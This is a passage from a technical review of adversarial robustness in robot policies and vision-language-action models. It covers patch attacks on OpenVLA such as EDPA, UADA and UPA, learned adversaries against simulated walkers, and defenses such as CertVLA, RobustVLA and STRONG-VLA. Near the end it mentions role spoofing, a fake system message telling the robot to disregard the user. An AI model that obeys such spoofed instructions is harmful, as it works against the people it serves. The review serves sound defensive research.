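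Dai and colleagues prove that linear feature extractors have an expansion function between the usual limits on pixel changes, provided the extractors don't respond far more strongly to some directions of change than to others. They could not prove this for neural networks, so they measured 315 snapshots of trained classifiers for each of two training attacks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the measurements. This is encouraging, but another classifier could still fall above the line.

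They also added a penalty for variation over S to adversarial training. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last two columns, the attacker uses the training attack or the additional attacks named there, whichever does more damage.

| Trained against | Variation penalty | Ordinary pictures | Training attack | Plus warping | Plus all additional attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
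| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The two L2-trained classifiers are almost equally robust to the attack they were trained on, but when the attacker can warp the pictures, one is 0.8% accurate and the other 34.4%. Accuracy under the attacks used in training can therefore be a very poor predictor of accuracy under other attacks. The penalty lowered accuracy on unperturbed pictures, and even with it the classifiers got nearly nine in ten pictures wrong when the attacker could choose among all the attacks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly. The bounds also apply only to single pictures, not to closed-loop control.

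### Optimal but fragile controllers

Control engineers argued over a similar problem in the 1990s. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) examined controllers from several standard design methods, including H∞ control, on which Pinto and colleagues based RARL. It gave examples in which vanishingly small changes to a controller's own coefficients made the system unstable. A design can protect against errors in the model of the machine while leaving errors in the controller out of Ω. For a neural policy, a comparable omission would be rounding its weights to fit a small onboard computer.

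In one example, the aim was to keep the system stable if its gain, the strength of its reaction to an error, turned out higher than planned. The optimal controller could tolerate a gain of up to 3.5 times the planned value, but the system became unstable if the gain fell more than 0.08% below the planned value.

The debate continued in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?" [with reply]* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila objected that the problem was already well known and that the examples came mostly from textbooks, with design criteria too simple for real use. He argued that sensible criteria and a numerically robust way of writing the controller would largely prevent the problem. In their reply, Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

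In *Fragility problem revisited* (2007), Moreira and Basilio recalculated the examples and found that the original measure exaggerated fragility, in one case enormously. For a magnetic suspension system, it implied that a change of about 10⁻¹³% in the coefficients could cause instability, but the system could tolerate 6.58%. In the gain example, the tolerance was still only 0.0377%. They blamed the design criterion, because raising the upper limit on the gain as far as possible also brought the lower limit closer to the planned value. With a criterion that protects in both directions, the new controller was stable at gains between 0.75 and 1.50 times the planned value and tolerated changes of 14.2% in its coefficients.

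In the gain example, as with the two sensors, more protection on one side means less on the other. Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that a controller can be optimal for its criterion and fragile outside it, though a better criterion can avoid this, as their critics argued. To choose a better criterion, the designer has to realize which perturbation is missing. A low gain was an obvious candidate here, but a robot working among people and unfamiliar objects can meet many perturbations that are harder to anticipate.

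### What CertVLA certifies

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a defense for VLAs, provides a guarantee without searching for the worst case. It certifies individual runs against attacks on one connected region of each camera image. The region must fit inside a square of fixed size, but the attacker can fill it with any pattern, adapt the pattern to the defense and move the region between decisions.

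The method hides parts of the image behind square masks. For example, if the masks are 75 pixels wide and start every 38 pixels, any patch up to 38 pixels wide fits entirely behind at least one of them. Since the patch's location is unknown, each decision requires a series of checks.

1. Hide part of the image with one mask and compute the policy's action.
2. Keep that mask in place, add a second one and compute the action again. Repeat this for every possible second mask.
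3. If the action stays nearly the same each time, carry out the action from step 1 and certify the decision. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the whole patch. The certified action is therefore close to one the policy would have chosen with the patch erased. This holds for any pattern in the patch, so even a better search algorithm cannot find one that breaks the guarantee. But with 64 masks, a certified decision takes at least 65 runs of the policy and may take more than 4,000.

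Lu and colleagues set the tolerance for "nearly the same" using runs without an attack. They chose a strict value that lets up to half of those runs miss certification. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow larger deviations. The table shows their average results under patch attacks on the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that produces several actions at a time, and π0.5 is a later version of π0.

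| Policy | Successful runs (%) | Successful runs with every decision certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 |

The certificate also covers adversarial textures on the surfaces of objects, as long as the altered area fits inside the square. With π0.5, 88.5% of runs under texture attacks were both successful and certified. Such textures were already in Ω, so this result does not show transfer to perturbations outside it, though Lu and colleagues describe it as transfer beyond flat patches.

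A patch looks twice as wide at half the distance, so it may outgrow the square that the certificate covers as the wrist camera approaches. Lu and colleagues found that certifying larger patches reduced both success and certification. The certificate does not cover rotating the image or dimming the lights, which change pixels everywhere, or a push on the arm, which does not act through the pixels.

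Even within Ω, a certificate guarantees only that each action is close to one the policy would have chosen in the same situation with the patch erased. That choice may itself be a mistake, so the robot can still fail its task. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues must also assume that every run made up of actions that meet this guarantee reaches the goal. They support this assumption with tests in which policies worked from masked images, but they do not prove it for any particular policy and task.

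On a real arm, a patch reduced π0.5's successes from nine in ten trials to four. With the defense, the arm succeeded in six trials, three of them fully certified. The difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance.

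## The same perturbations found by a different search algorithm

A certificate like CertVLA's holds no matter which algorithm an attacker uses, but most retrained policies have no certificate. Engineers trained them on failures that one search algorithm found. A different algorithm searching the same perturbation set with the same budget may find other failures.

If the original search found the policy's minimum score over Ω, a new algorithm could at best match it. A lower score therefore means that the original search missed the minimum.

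Search algorithms can miss the most damaging perturbations because many maximize something easier to compute than lost reward, such as the change in the policy's action, and many choose each perturbation without planning ahead. Suppose false observations can make a robot stumble, which loses it 1 point each time, or steer it toward a staircase, which loses it nothing for nine steps and 100 points on the tenth. An algorithm that looks only one step ahead starts with stumbles and may never find the staircase, so it takes away about 10 points over ten steps, while one that plans takes away 100. Retraining against the stumbles would leave the robot just as likely to fall down the stairs.

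### Observation errors in simulated locomotion

The best-documented case is a series of studies from 2020 and 2021 on simulated walking robots. They all used the same perturbation set, in which an adversary could change each number the policy observed by up to a fixed amount at every step, but could not change the robot's true state.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, began with a bound. Let s be the true state and ŝ any observation the budget allows in its place. The expected total reward that a policy loses to the worst adversary is at most

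α · (largest total variation distance between the policy's actions at s and at ŝ),

where α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · (largest reward per step).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, α is about 19,800, but the policy can't lose more than 100 points in total. The bound is therefore informative only if no allowed error changes the probability of any set of actions by more than about half a percentage point. That is too strict to guarantee much in practice, but it suggested a training method. The policy pays a penalty if its action changes when its observation changes slightly. For a robot with one motor, the penalty is

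½ · sum over visited states s of max over ŝ of [(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ]²,

where μ is the policy's average action and σ is the random spread around it. In one version, Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the inner maximum with a computed upper bound, so this part of the training did not rely on a search to find the worst ŝ. However, a small change in action can still cost a lot of reward if it comes at the wrong moment, for instance just as a foot lands.

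They compared this smoothing penalty with training the policy under attack, using a search for observations to which the policy's own value network gave a low value. Training under attack performed badly. On Hopper, the reward without any attack fell from 3168 to 174 when they attacked half of the training steps, and to 6 when they attacked all of them.

The following year, most of the same team introduced a much stronger search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, pointed out that when the policy is fixed, choosing the errors is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary receives the true state, chooses what the policy will observe, and earns the negative of the policy's reward. Under mild conditions this problem has an optimal solution, which is the worst adversary for that policy, but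 a neural network trained on the problem only approximates it.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also showed that smoothing the network can't remove every weakness. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a target and avoid traps. It followed the best route and used no neural network, yet an adversary that misreported its position by one cell made it run into a trap repeatedly. A policy with a memory of eight internal states earned almost the full reward against the same adversary. The researchers therefore trained policies with memory in alternation with a learned adversary, and got their best results when they also kept the smoothing penalty.

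The learned adversary works less well when the policy observes many numbers (111 for Ant, the four-legged robot), because it has to choose an error for each one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the work between a learned "director", which chooses how the policy's action should change, and a separate calculation, which looks for an observation error that pushes the action that way. The director's choices are much simpler because a robot has far fewer motors than observations, but the method needs access to the policy's internals.

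The table shows average rewards on Ant with an error limit of 0.15 on each rescaled observation. The first row is for no attack and the last is for the director.

| How the errors are chosen | Ordinary training | Smoothing penalty | Memory, penalty and learned adversary | Trained against the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5687 | 4292 | 5359 | 5469 |
| At random | 5261 | 4986 | 5366 | 5496 |
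| To change the action most | 1759 | 4662 | 5240 | 5328 |
| To lower an estimate of future reward | 268 | 3412 | 4136 | 4124 |
| By the learned adversary | −872 | 2511 | 3765 | 3694 |
| By the director | −2580 | −1296 | 220 | 2986 |

The searches available in 2020 reduced the reward of the policy with the smoothing penalty from 4292 to no lower than 3412. With the same policy and budget, the learned adversary reduced it to 2511 and the director reduced it to −1296. A negative reward means that the robot did worse than standing still, for instance by walking backward. The policy had seemed robust in 2020 only because the earlier searches missed these more damaging perturbations.

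Sun and colleagues proved that solving either the learned adversary's problem or the director's exactly would give a worst-case attack, so the gap between the two on Ant comes from how well each could be solved in practice. The gap can be much wider for policies that use images. On the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an ordinary policy scored 21 without an attack and 20 under the learned adversary. With the same budget and number of training steps, the director lowered its score to −21. A robot policy that uses a camera can therefore easily appear robust only because the search failed to find a strong attack.

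### How much protection survives a stronger search

Scores under the director were low, but the ordinary policy scored even lower, so robust training still helped. In the table below, each gain is the robust policy's reward minus that of an ordinary policy under the same search. This difference measures how well robust training transfers from one search to another. The robust policy is the one with memory that trained against the learned adversary.

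| Robot | Gain under the learned adversary | Gain under the director | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1136 | 1072 | 94% |
| Walker2d | 2577 | 420 | 16% |
| HalfCheetah | 5718 | 2932 | 51% |
| Ant | 4637 | 2800 | 60% |

The gain stayed positive on all four robots, which is evidence against the claim that a policy is as fragile as before under any new search algorithm. But it shrank on every robot and nearly disappeared on Walker2d. Each comparison uses only one trained policy of each kind, and results vary considerably between training runs, so the exact share of the gain that remained is uncertain. The policies were also trained from scratch, so the comparisons don't measure transfer in the strict sense, which is a change in one policy after retraining.

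How much of the protection came from the adversary is also unclear. On Ant, training against the learned adversary without memory or the smoothing penalty gave a worst score of 33, meaning the lowest reward under any of six searches. Adding memory raised this to 716, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 3765. The penalty alone gave 2511. On Ant at least, the smoothing penalty, which encourages steady actions, seems to have contributed more than training against the adversary.

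Training against a weak search helps even less. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues again trained policies on errors chosen with the help of a value network. This time the policies learned their tasks, but on two of the four robots their worst scores were no better than those of ordinary policies.

| Robot | Ordinary training, worst score | Trained against the value-network search, worst score |
|---|---|---|
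| Hopper | 636 | 291 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 733 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 447 |
| Ant | −872 | −672 |

That search had reduced the ordinary Ant policy's reward only from 5687 to 4934, so it exposed few of the failures that a better search could find. This fits the view that a policy's robustness is limited to what it was trained on. However, the worst score fell on some tasks and rose on others, with no consistent sign of harm.

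Weaker searches are still useful when a stronger one is available. On Hopper, the policy trained against the director earned 2521 under the director but only 1529 under the older learned adversary. The policy trained against the learned adversary earned 1772 under that same adversary. Sun and colleagues suggested that a policy trained against their attack might withstand any other attack with the same limits, but the Hopper result goes against this. The director can find the worst case for one policy and miss it for another, and training against the director changes which errors it finds most easily.

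A sensible test therefore runs several searches and keeps the lowest score. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this with hundreds of adversaries per policy. They also trained 21 policies for each method and reported the one with median robustness, which guards against choosing a lucky run. But a search using the director later found lower scores for policies that had passed this test.

### A smaller set that does more damage

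Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, exposed missed failures by taking options away from the adversary. In the usual set, the error p_t at step t only has to stay within the budget, so it can point one way at one step and the opposite way at the next. They added a limit on how fast it may change:

‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄,

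with ε̄ usually a fifth of ε. Their motive was partly realism, since a wind that blows from the southeast rarely turns northwest a moment later.

Every sequence that meets both limits also belongs to the full set, so the worst restricted attack cannot do more damage than the worst attack in the full set. Yet WocaR-PPO, a policy trained specifically for worst-case observation errors, earned more reward under attack when Liang and colleagues relaxed the limit on changes. An exact search of the full set would have found an attack at least as damaging as the restricted ones, so the search they used must have missed such attacks.

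Errors that change slowly can be so damaging because their effects add up rather than cancel. Suppose each error moves a robot one centimeter to the left or right. After 100 steps, the robot ends up roughly 10 centimeters off course if the directions are random, but a meter off if they are all the same. Both sequences obey the same budget, but nothing in particular leads an algorithm that chooses each error separately to keep the same direction. Limiting how fast the errors can change rules out most of the sequences whose effects cancel, which leaves fewer poor choices to explore.

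This also shows that the smoothing penalty, which makes each change in action small, can still let a long series of small changes in one direction bring the robot down. Liang and colleagues observed that WocaR-PPO tended to fall to one side under their attack.

Their training method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of robot policies and another of adversaries. Each new robot policy trains against a mixture of the existing adversaries, and each new adversary trains against a mixture of the existing robot policies. The mixtures give more weight to opponents that are harder to beat. These collections resemble the populations of Vinitsky and colleagues, except that the members of those populations all trained at the same time from the start.

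Liang and colleagues tested each policy against new adversaries trained from scratch to attack it. When observation errors changed slowly, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the best alternative's. One of the alternatives had been trained in alternation with an adversary whose errors were also limited to slow changes, so training on such errors doesn't explain GRAD's whole lead.

GRAD was trained only against adversaries whose perturbations had to change gradually, but it also did well when perturbations could change freely. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, it beat the alternatives by 40% when perturbations to the robot's actions had to change gradually and by 17% when they could change freely. This supports the view that training against varied adversaries helps a policy withstand perturbations found by a new search algorithm. But GRAD's advantage could come partly from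 stronger adversaries rather than more varied ones, and it may need many rounds of training to settle.

### New failures from the same search

A policy can also fail when engineers rerun the same algorithm. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied contests between simulated humanoid robots whose policies had trained against copies of themselves. They trained opponents that could affect a victim's observations only by moving. These opponents won reliably with behavior that looked random and uncoordinated.

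Gleave and colleagues then retrained a victim against one such opponent. The victim learned to withstand that opponent, but when they ran the search again, they found a new one that beat the retrained victim. Retraining had fixed one failure but not the wider weakness behind it, and a test against only the first opponent would have missed that weakness.

When a perturbation was found therefore matters as much as which algorithm found it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' work on locomotion used new algorithms and fresh searches, as did Liang's, so their results are more informative than a test with saved perturbations would have been.

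### Three kinds of patch against OpenVLA

For VLAs, the most direct comparison between search algorithms concerns patches in the camera image. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang et al., 2025) introduced attacks that reduced success by up to 100% in some simulated tasks. One, UADA, searches for a patch that makes the robot's actions differ as much as possible from the correct ones. Another, UPA, searches for a patch that turns the arm's movement away from its intended direction.

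Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced a search called EDPA, which targets an earlier stage of the policy, the image encoder. The encoder turns a camera image into lists of numbers, called features, that the rest of the model uses to choose an action. EDPA searches for a patch that changes those features and disrupts their match with the written instruction. The search doesn't require knowing what action the robot will take.

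All three searches used patches of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of its area. They therefore worked with the same family and budget but with different measures of damage. To harden OpenVLA, Xu, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned only its image encoder, on patches from EDPA. Let E₀ be the original encoder, E the new one, v an ordinary image and v′ the same image with a patch. Training minimized the average of

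½ · ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ · ‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖².

The first term keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged so that the rest of the policy still works. The second pulls the features of a patched image toward those of the clean one. Training used both intermediate and finished patches from the search, which was regularly restarted from a random patch so that the encoder would not adapt to a single pattern.

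There is good reason to expect some transfer to UADA and UPA, because every patch has to pass through the encoder to affect an action. If no patch of this size changed the encoder's features, none could do harm, whatever its objective. In practice some change remains, and a small change in features can cause a large error if the action depends on it strongly.

The table shows how often OpenVLA failed its tasks, in percent, before and after the encoder was hardened.

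| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 → 17.9 | 12.0 → 17.3 | 26.9 → 22.8 | 48.1 → 49.0 | +1.5 |
| Random noise | 34.8 → 19.4 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | −19.6 |
| EDPA | 100.0 → 39.4 | 100.0 → 58.6 | 100.0 → 73.9 | 100.0 → 91.2 | −34.2 |
| UPA | 99.1 → 46.6 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 99.6 → 86.7 | −36.0 |
| UADA | 98.9 → 65.4 | 92.5 → 58.8 | 98.6 → 91.6 | 99.6 → 97.4 | −19.1 |

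On average, the hardened policy improved about as much against UPA as against EDPA, the search used in its training. It improved little more than half as much against UADA. Under random noise patches, its failure rate was almost the same as with no patch, so testing only with noise would have made the problem look solved.

The improvement varied widely between suites. Against UADA, failure fell by 33.5 points on Spatial but by only 2.2 on Long, partly because OpenVLA already failed about half of the Long tasks without a patch, which left less room for improvement. But the defense also achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement on Long. Matching the hardened policy's failure rate without a patch would have required a drop of 81.0 points on Spatial and 50.6 on Long, so the defense achieved 41% of the possible improvement on Spatial and 4% on Long. This may be because longer tasks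 give the remaining errors more chances to cause a failure.

Before hardening, all three searches made OpenVLA fail nearly every task, so its scores could not show which search was strongest. After hardening, UADA caused the most failures in every suite, averaging 78.3% compared with 65.8% for EDPA, the search used in training. Testing the hardened policy only with EDPA would have put its worst-case success at 34.2%, but UADA reduced it to 21.7%.

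### Replayed or recomputed patches

These gains mean different things depending on whether Xu, Koh and colleagues searched for new patches against the hardened encoder or reused patches made for the original one. They do not say which they did for EDPA, UADA or UPA.

If the researchers recomputed the patches for the hardened policy, the 36.0-point fall in failure rate under UPA is strong evidence that robustness transfers between search algorithms, because even patches optimized against that policy would have succeeded much less often than before. If they replayed old patches, the fall shows only that patches designed for one set of weights work less well on another. A fresh search might bring the failure rate back up.

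In another experiment, Xu, Koh and colleagues made EDPA patches for the base version of OpenVLA and used them against the versions fine-tuned for LIBERO. This fine-tuning was ordinary task training, with no defense against patches. The base model's patches caused failure in 75.1% of runs on average, compared with 100% for patches made directly for the fine-tuned versions. The weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning thus lowered the failure rate under replayed patches by about 25 points.

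That comes close to the 34.2-point improvement against EDPA and exceeds the improvement against UADA. The comparison is imperfect, because adapting a model to LIBERO may change it more than hardening its encoder does. But the result still means that a replay test needs a control, such as an encoder fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary images, to show how much of the improvement came from learning to resist patches.

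Replaying old patches can make a policy look more robust than it is, but it can't explain a failure that still occurs. The 97.4% failure rate under UADA on Long therefore counts heavily against the defense whether the patches were old or new. If they were old, the hardened policy could not withstand even patches designed for its predecessor. The falls in failure rate under UPA could be strong evidence of robustness if the patches were new, but could mean very little if they were old.

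Later work on VLAs suggests that the difference can be large. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' patch experiment on the Long suite, the gain under new patches was less than half the gain under replayed ones. If the 36.0-point gain against UPA shrank in the same proportion, it would fall to about 16 points. This estimate is rough because their defense was different. Their retrained policies also gained almost nothing against a second kind of attack on the camera image, far less than the average gains against UADA and UPA.

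In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues describe most existing patches as overfitted to a single model and ineffective against models whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, which is another reason to distrust replay. They search for one patch that works on unfamiliar designs, fine-tuned versions and real robots. Replaying such a patch on a hardened policy would be a harder test, because a change of weights alone would be less likely to defeat it. A full adaptive comparison would rerun EDPA, UPA and UADA on both the original and the hardened policy, with the same amount of computation for each, and report the lowest success rate.

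## Held-out perturbation families and channels in vision-language-action models

EDPA, UPA and UADA all attack OpenVLA through the camera, so training the policy against one and testing it on another doesn't test perturbations to the instruction, the action or the physical environment. A working robot may also receive a garbled command, drift because a motor is worn, or be bumped by someone walking past. Since late 2025, several groups have trained VLAs on some of these perturbations and tested them on others. Most of their tests draw perturbations at random from a fixed range instead of searching for damaging ones, so the scores measure average robustness, even for families the policies trained on.

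### How RobustVLA trains a policy

RobustVLA, Guo and colleagues' method, adds two penalties to ordinary VLA training, one for noisy actions and one for perturbed inputs. The model learns only from recorded demonstrations, so the robot never acts under a perturbation during training.

The action penalty depends on how π0 generates actions. π0 starts from random numbers A⁰ and changes them in small steps until they form an action. In training, a demonstration supplies the correct action A¹. The network receives the robot's observation and a random point on the straight line between A⁰ and A¹, and must predict the line's direction, u = A⁰ − A¹. If it predicts v, the loss is ‖v − u‖².

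RobustVLA searches for the noise that raises this loss most when added to the demonstrated action, up to a limit b = 0.03 on each component. If the network's error in one component is r, the worst noise turns its squared error into

(|r| + b)² = r² + 2b|r| + b²,

ignoring the noise's slight effect on the network's input. The last term is constant, but the middle one grows with the error that was already there. The noise adds 0.0015 to the squared error when r = 0.01 and 0.0189 when r = 0.3, so training concentrates on demonstrations that the network fits badly. Guo and colleagues also compare the method to label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly blurred answers to keep it from becoming overconfident.

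For the input penalty, the network receives an altered image or instruction but must still predict the direction that leads to the original action. This assumes that the alteration leaves the task unchanged. A bandit algorithm, a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, selects the type of alteration. At training step n, it picks the type i with the highest

(recent increase in loss under i) + √(log n / n_i),

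where n_i is how often it has already picked that type. After 1,000 steps, the second term is 0.83 for a type picked 10 times and 0.12 for one picked 500 times. A short gradient search also adds pixel noise of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

When Guo and colleagues removed the selection rule but kept both penalties, the success rate under shifted images fell from 92.7% to 62.3%, below the 74.6% that π0 achieved without robustness training.

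### Transfer between channels on π0

Guo and colleagues report results for π0 trained with each penalty alone, which extend the few cells shown earlier into a rough transfer table for all 17 families. The first column of figures is π0's success rate in percent, and the others are changes in percentage points. Rows that cover several families show a simple average calculated from the published success rates.

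| Test | π0 | Action noise only | Perturbed inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (5 families) | 44.5 | +8.3 | +4.0 | +8.8 |
| Observation (6 families) | 62.6 | −0.6 | +24.5 | +27.4 |
| Instruction (3 families) | 80.9 | −0.5 | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| External force | 37.1 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| Irrelevant objects and lighting | 93.7 | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.2 |

Training on action noise left average success under observation perturbations almost unchanged because large gains and losses canceled out. Besides the gain under dead pixels and the loss under rotation already mentioned, success rose 4.3 points under image noise and fell 7.8 points under color jitter and 11.4 points under image shift.

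Robustness training aimed at one channel does not generally benefit others. Training on action noise improved six of the 12 tests outside the action channel and worsened the other six, for an average change of −0.4 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that such training can benefit other channels, and they cite dead pixels, where it did help.

They argue that the benefit arises because robust actions counteract the drift that noisy images cause. This explanation fits dead pixels if their locations change from frame to frame, because the resulting action errors then vary much as action noise does. But a shifted image misplaces everything in the same direction for as long as the shift lasts. As in the earlier example of a camera with a constant error, training with disturbed motion gives the policy no way to detect the mistake.

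Training on perturbed inputs raised the average across the five action families by 4.0 points, mostly because of a 14.0-point gain under action bias; the other four gained 1.5 points on average. A biased motor moves the gripper to positions that do not appear in the demonstrations, and Guo and colleagues suggest that training on altered inputs helps the policy cope with them. The training could instead have lowered performance under action bias, because it teaches the policy to keep its original action when the image shifts. When the gripper is off course, the wrist camera's image also shifts, but the policy needs to change its action.

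Robustness also falls off quickly within the action channel once perturbations exceed the trained budget. Training on action noise gained 21.9 points on action bias, which lies at the limit of that budget. It gained only 3.8 to 6.8 points on the other four action tests, which go beyond the budget with wider noise, sudden spikes or components flipped to an extreme value. Doubling the training budget to 0.06 did not help. The full method averaged 53.2% over the five action families, compared with 53.3% before, and lost 1.6 points without perturbations.

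The instruction row is harder to explain. Neither penalty raised the average alone, but together they raised it by 7.6 points. Under changed vocabulary, the penalties changed the score by +2.8 and −1.0 points separately and by +12.6 together. This pattern is consistent with breadth of training creating robustness that no single part provides. It could also be ordinary variation between training runs, since Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs, error bars or episode counts for these results.

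Training π0 on randomly chosen input perturbations raised its observation average by 7.3 points, far less than the 24.5 from the searched version of RobustVLA, and lowered its instruction average by 11.6. As with the humanoid robot in the study by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, choosing perturbations by the damage they did worked better than drawing them uniformly at random. The searched version also trained on pixel noise found by gradient search, so the choice of perturbation type may not explain the whole difference.

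The 24.5 points should not count as transfer, because Guo and colleagues do not list the input perturbations used in training and use the same symbol, Ω, for the training and test sets. Some of the six observation families may have been new to the policy, but they do not identify which. Only the cross-channel columns and the external-force results clearly measure transfer.

### How new is a push?

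Guo and colleagues apply a 200-newton push every 40 to 50 time steps and call it an unseen perturbation. The push acts through the physical environment, but they group it with action noise as a disturbance to the policy's output. By the common-effect argument, it should therefore be among the easiest new perturbations to withstand.

The full method raised success under pushes from 37.1% to 40.8%. This 3.7-point gain is slightly below the smallest of its gains in the action channel, which ranged from 4.6 points under Gaussian noise to 19.3 under action bias. A push thus resembles an action perturbation well outside the trained budget. The gain is also only about 6% of the difference between π0's success under pushes and the retrained policy's success without perturbation.

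If each score comes from only about 500 episodes, chance could explain a gain of this size. But Guo and colleagues found a similar gain on OpenVLA, from 15.0% to 18.2%, which makes a small real effect more plausible.

One reason for such weak transfer may be that the training data don't show what happens after a perturbation. When Pinto and colleagues' adversary pushed a walker, the next observation showed it off balance, and the policy learned from what followed. RobustVLA changes the demonstrated action but keeps the recorded observations, so its policy never practices from the position a push would leave it in. In imitation learning, the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Guo and colleagues similarly attribute π0's failures on a real arm to demonstrations that seldom include a recovery.

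The real-arm tests of RobustVLA left out pushes because a push could damage the robot. Instead, they used a neon lamp, disturbed motor calibration, interference with the serial connection, and spoken instructions with dialect or unusual word order. Simulated noise can only approximate these causes. With 25 demonstrations per task, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points above π0's, based on ten trials for each task and channel. This is the strongest evidence in the study that robustness carries over to new causes, but only within familiar channels. Part of the gap comes from having few demonstrations. On the one task repeated with 100 demonstrations, π0's success rate rose from 37.5% to 65.0%, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%.

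### Visual defenses and failures outside vision

BYOVLA, a defense that Guo and colleagues used for comparison, edits the camera image while the robot is operating and doesn't retrain the policy. It finds the regions of the image that affect the policy most and uses external models to repaint those that don't matter for the task. This makes it about 50 times slower than RobustVLA. On π0, it raised success under dead pixels by 22.3 points and average success across the observation channel by 4.0 points. Across the 11 families in the other three channels, the average change was 0.0, with individual changes between −1.8 and +1.1.

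Guo and colleagues infer that robustness to visual perturbations does not by itself extend to other channels. BYOVLA is a poor test of this idea because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the policy cannot learn a general skill. The zero gain is also specific to π0. On OpenVLA, BYOVLA raised success by 10.4 points when the instruction had a different sentence structure and by 13.3 points when it contained distracting or garbled text. A cleaner image may leave fewer wrong objects for the policy to choose when it misreads an instruction, but nobody has tested this explanation.

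A better test comes from Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, who retrained π0.5 for picking and placing objects with a real arm. They used three kinds of additional training data, none of which came from an adversarial search:

- wrist-camera images with an extra object pasted in, away from the path of the grasp
- detailed captions that name the hand, the object and the movement
- segments of random and failed movements, relabeled with what the robot actually did

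They then tried to provoke two kinds of failure, with 50 trials for each. In the first, the arm reaches for a distracting object near the wrist camera. In the second, the arm lifts even though the researchers have made the gripper close on nothing. The table gives failure rates in percent, with 95% intervals of plus or minus 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Additional training data | Reaches for the distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
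|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 82 |
| Image noise and dropout | 60 | 82 |
| Pasted-in objects | 36 | 80 |
| Detailed captions | 62 | 78 |
| Relabeled movements | 64 | 44 |
| Objects and movements | 34 | 40 |
| All three | 20 | 24 |

Training with pasted-in objects nearly halved distractor failures but hardly affected lifting after an empty grasp, while training with relabeled movements showed the opposite pattern. Noise and dropout, which change the image in other ways, gave little protection even from distractors. These results fit the view that robustness is limited to the perturbations used in training. They also fit an explanation based on common effects, since learning to ignore a salient object does not teach a policy what to do with an empty gripper.

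The last two rows give some evidence that using more kinds of data helps. Captions alone made little difference to either failure, but adding them to the other two kinds of data reduced the failure rates from 34% to 20% and from 40% to 24%. With 50 trials per rate, each drop is less than two standard errors, so a larger experiment would be needed to confirm it.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether a policy had avoided distractors by ignoring its wrist camera. Removing that camera reduced distractor failures to 12%, but the arm then selected the instructed object in only 48% of trials, compared with 90% for the policy trained on all three kinds of data. A policy can therefore fail less often under one perturbation while losing useful information.

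### Held-out instructions, and noise that did little harm

*STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also trains broadly without a search. It defines 28 perturbation types, 12 for instructions and 16 for images. Training begins with instructions, which are corrupted mildly at first and then more severely, and then does the same with images. At every step, the program draws perturbations at random from the types and severities currently allowed. A shorter stage on unperturbed demonstrations follows, to restore precision in the original task.

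Xie and colleagues kept some perturbation types for testing only, but they are inconsistent about whether these include role spoofing, in which a fake system message tells the robot to disregard the user. In one passage they reserve it for evaluation, but in another they add it in the second phase of instruction training. They report 68.14% success for the trained instruction types on OpenVLA, which matches the mean of seven types only if role spoofing is one of them. It is therefore safer to treat it as trained.

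That leaves nine held-out types. Three add distracting text (descriptions of irrelevant objects or the room, or a repetition of the instruction), two reword the instruction slightly, and four add image noise that changes from frame to frame. The table shows average success rates in percent before and after training.

| Test | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 70.3 → 69.3 | 96.5 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 92.5 |
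| Distracting text | 34.9 → 50.3 | 33.0 → 76.5 | 25.8 → 42.2 |
| Slight rewording | 59.8 → 64.1 | 90.0 → 90.6 | 89.8 → 90.4 |
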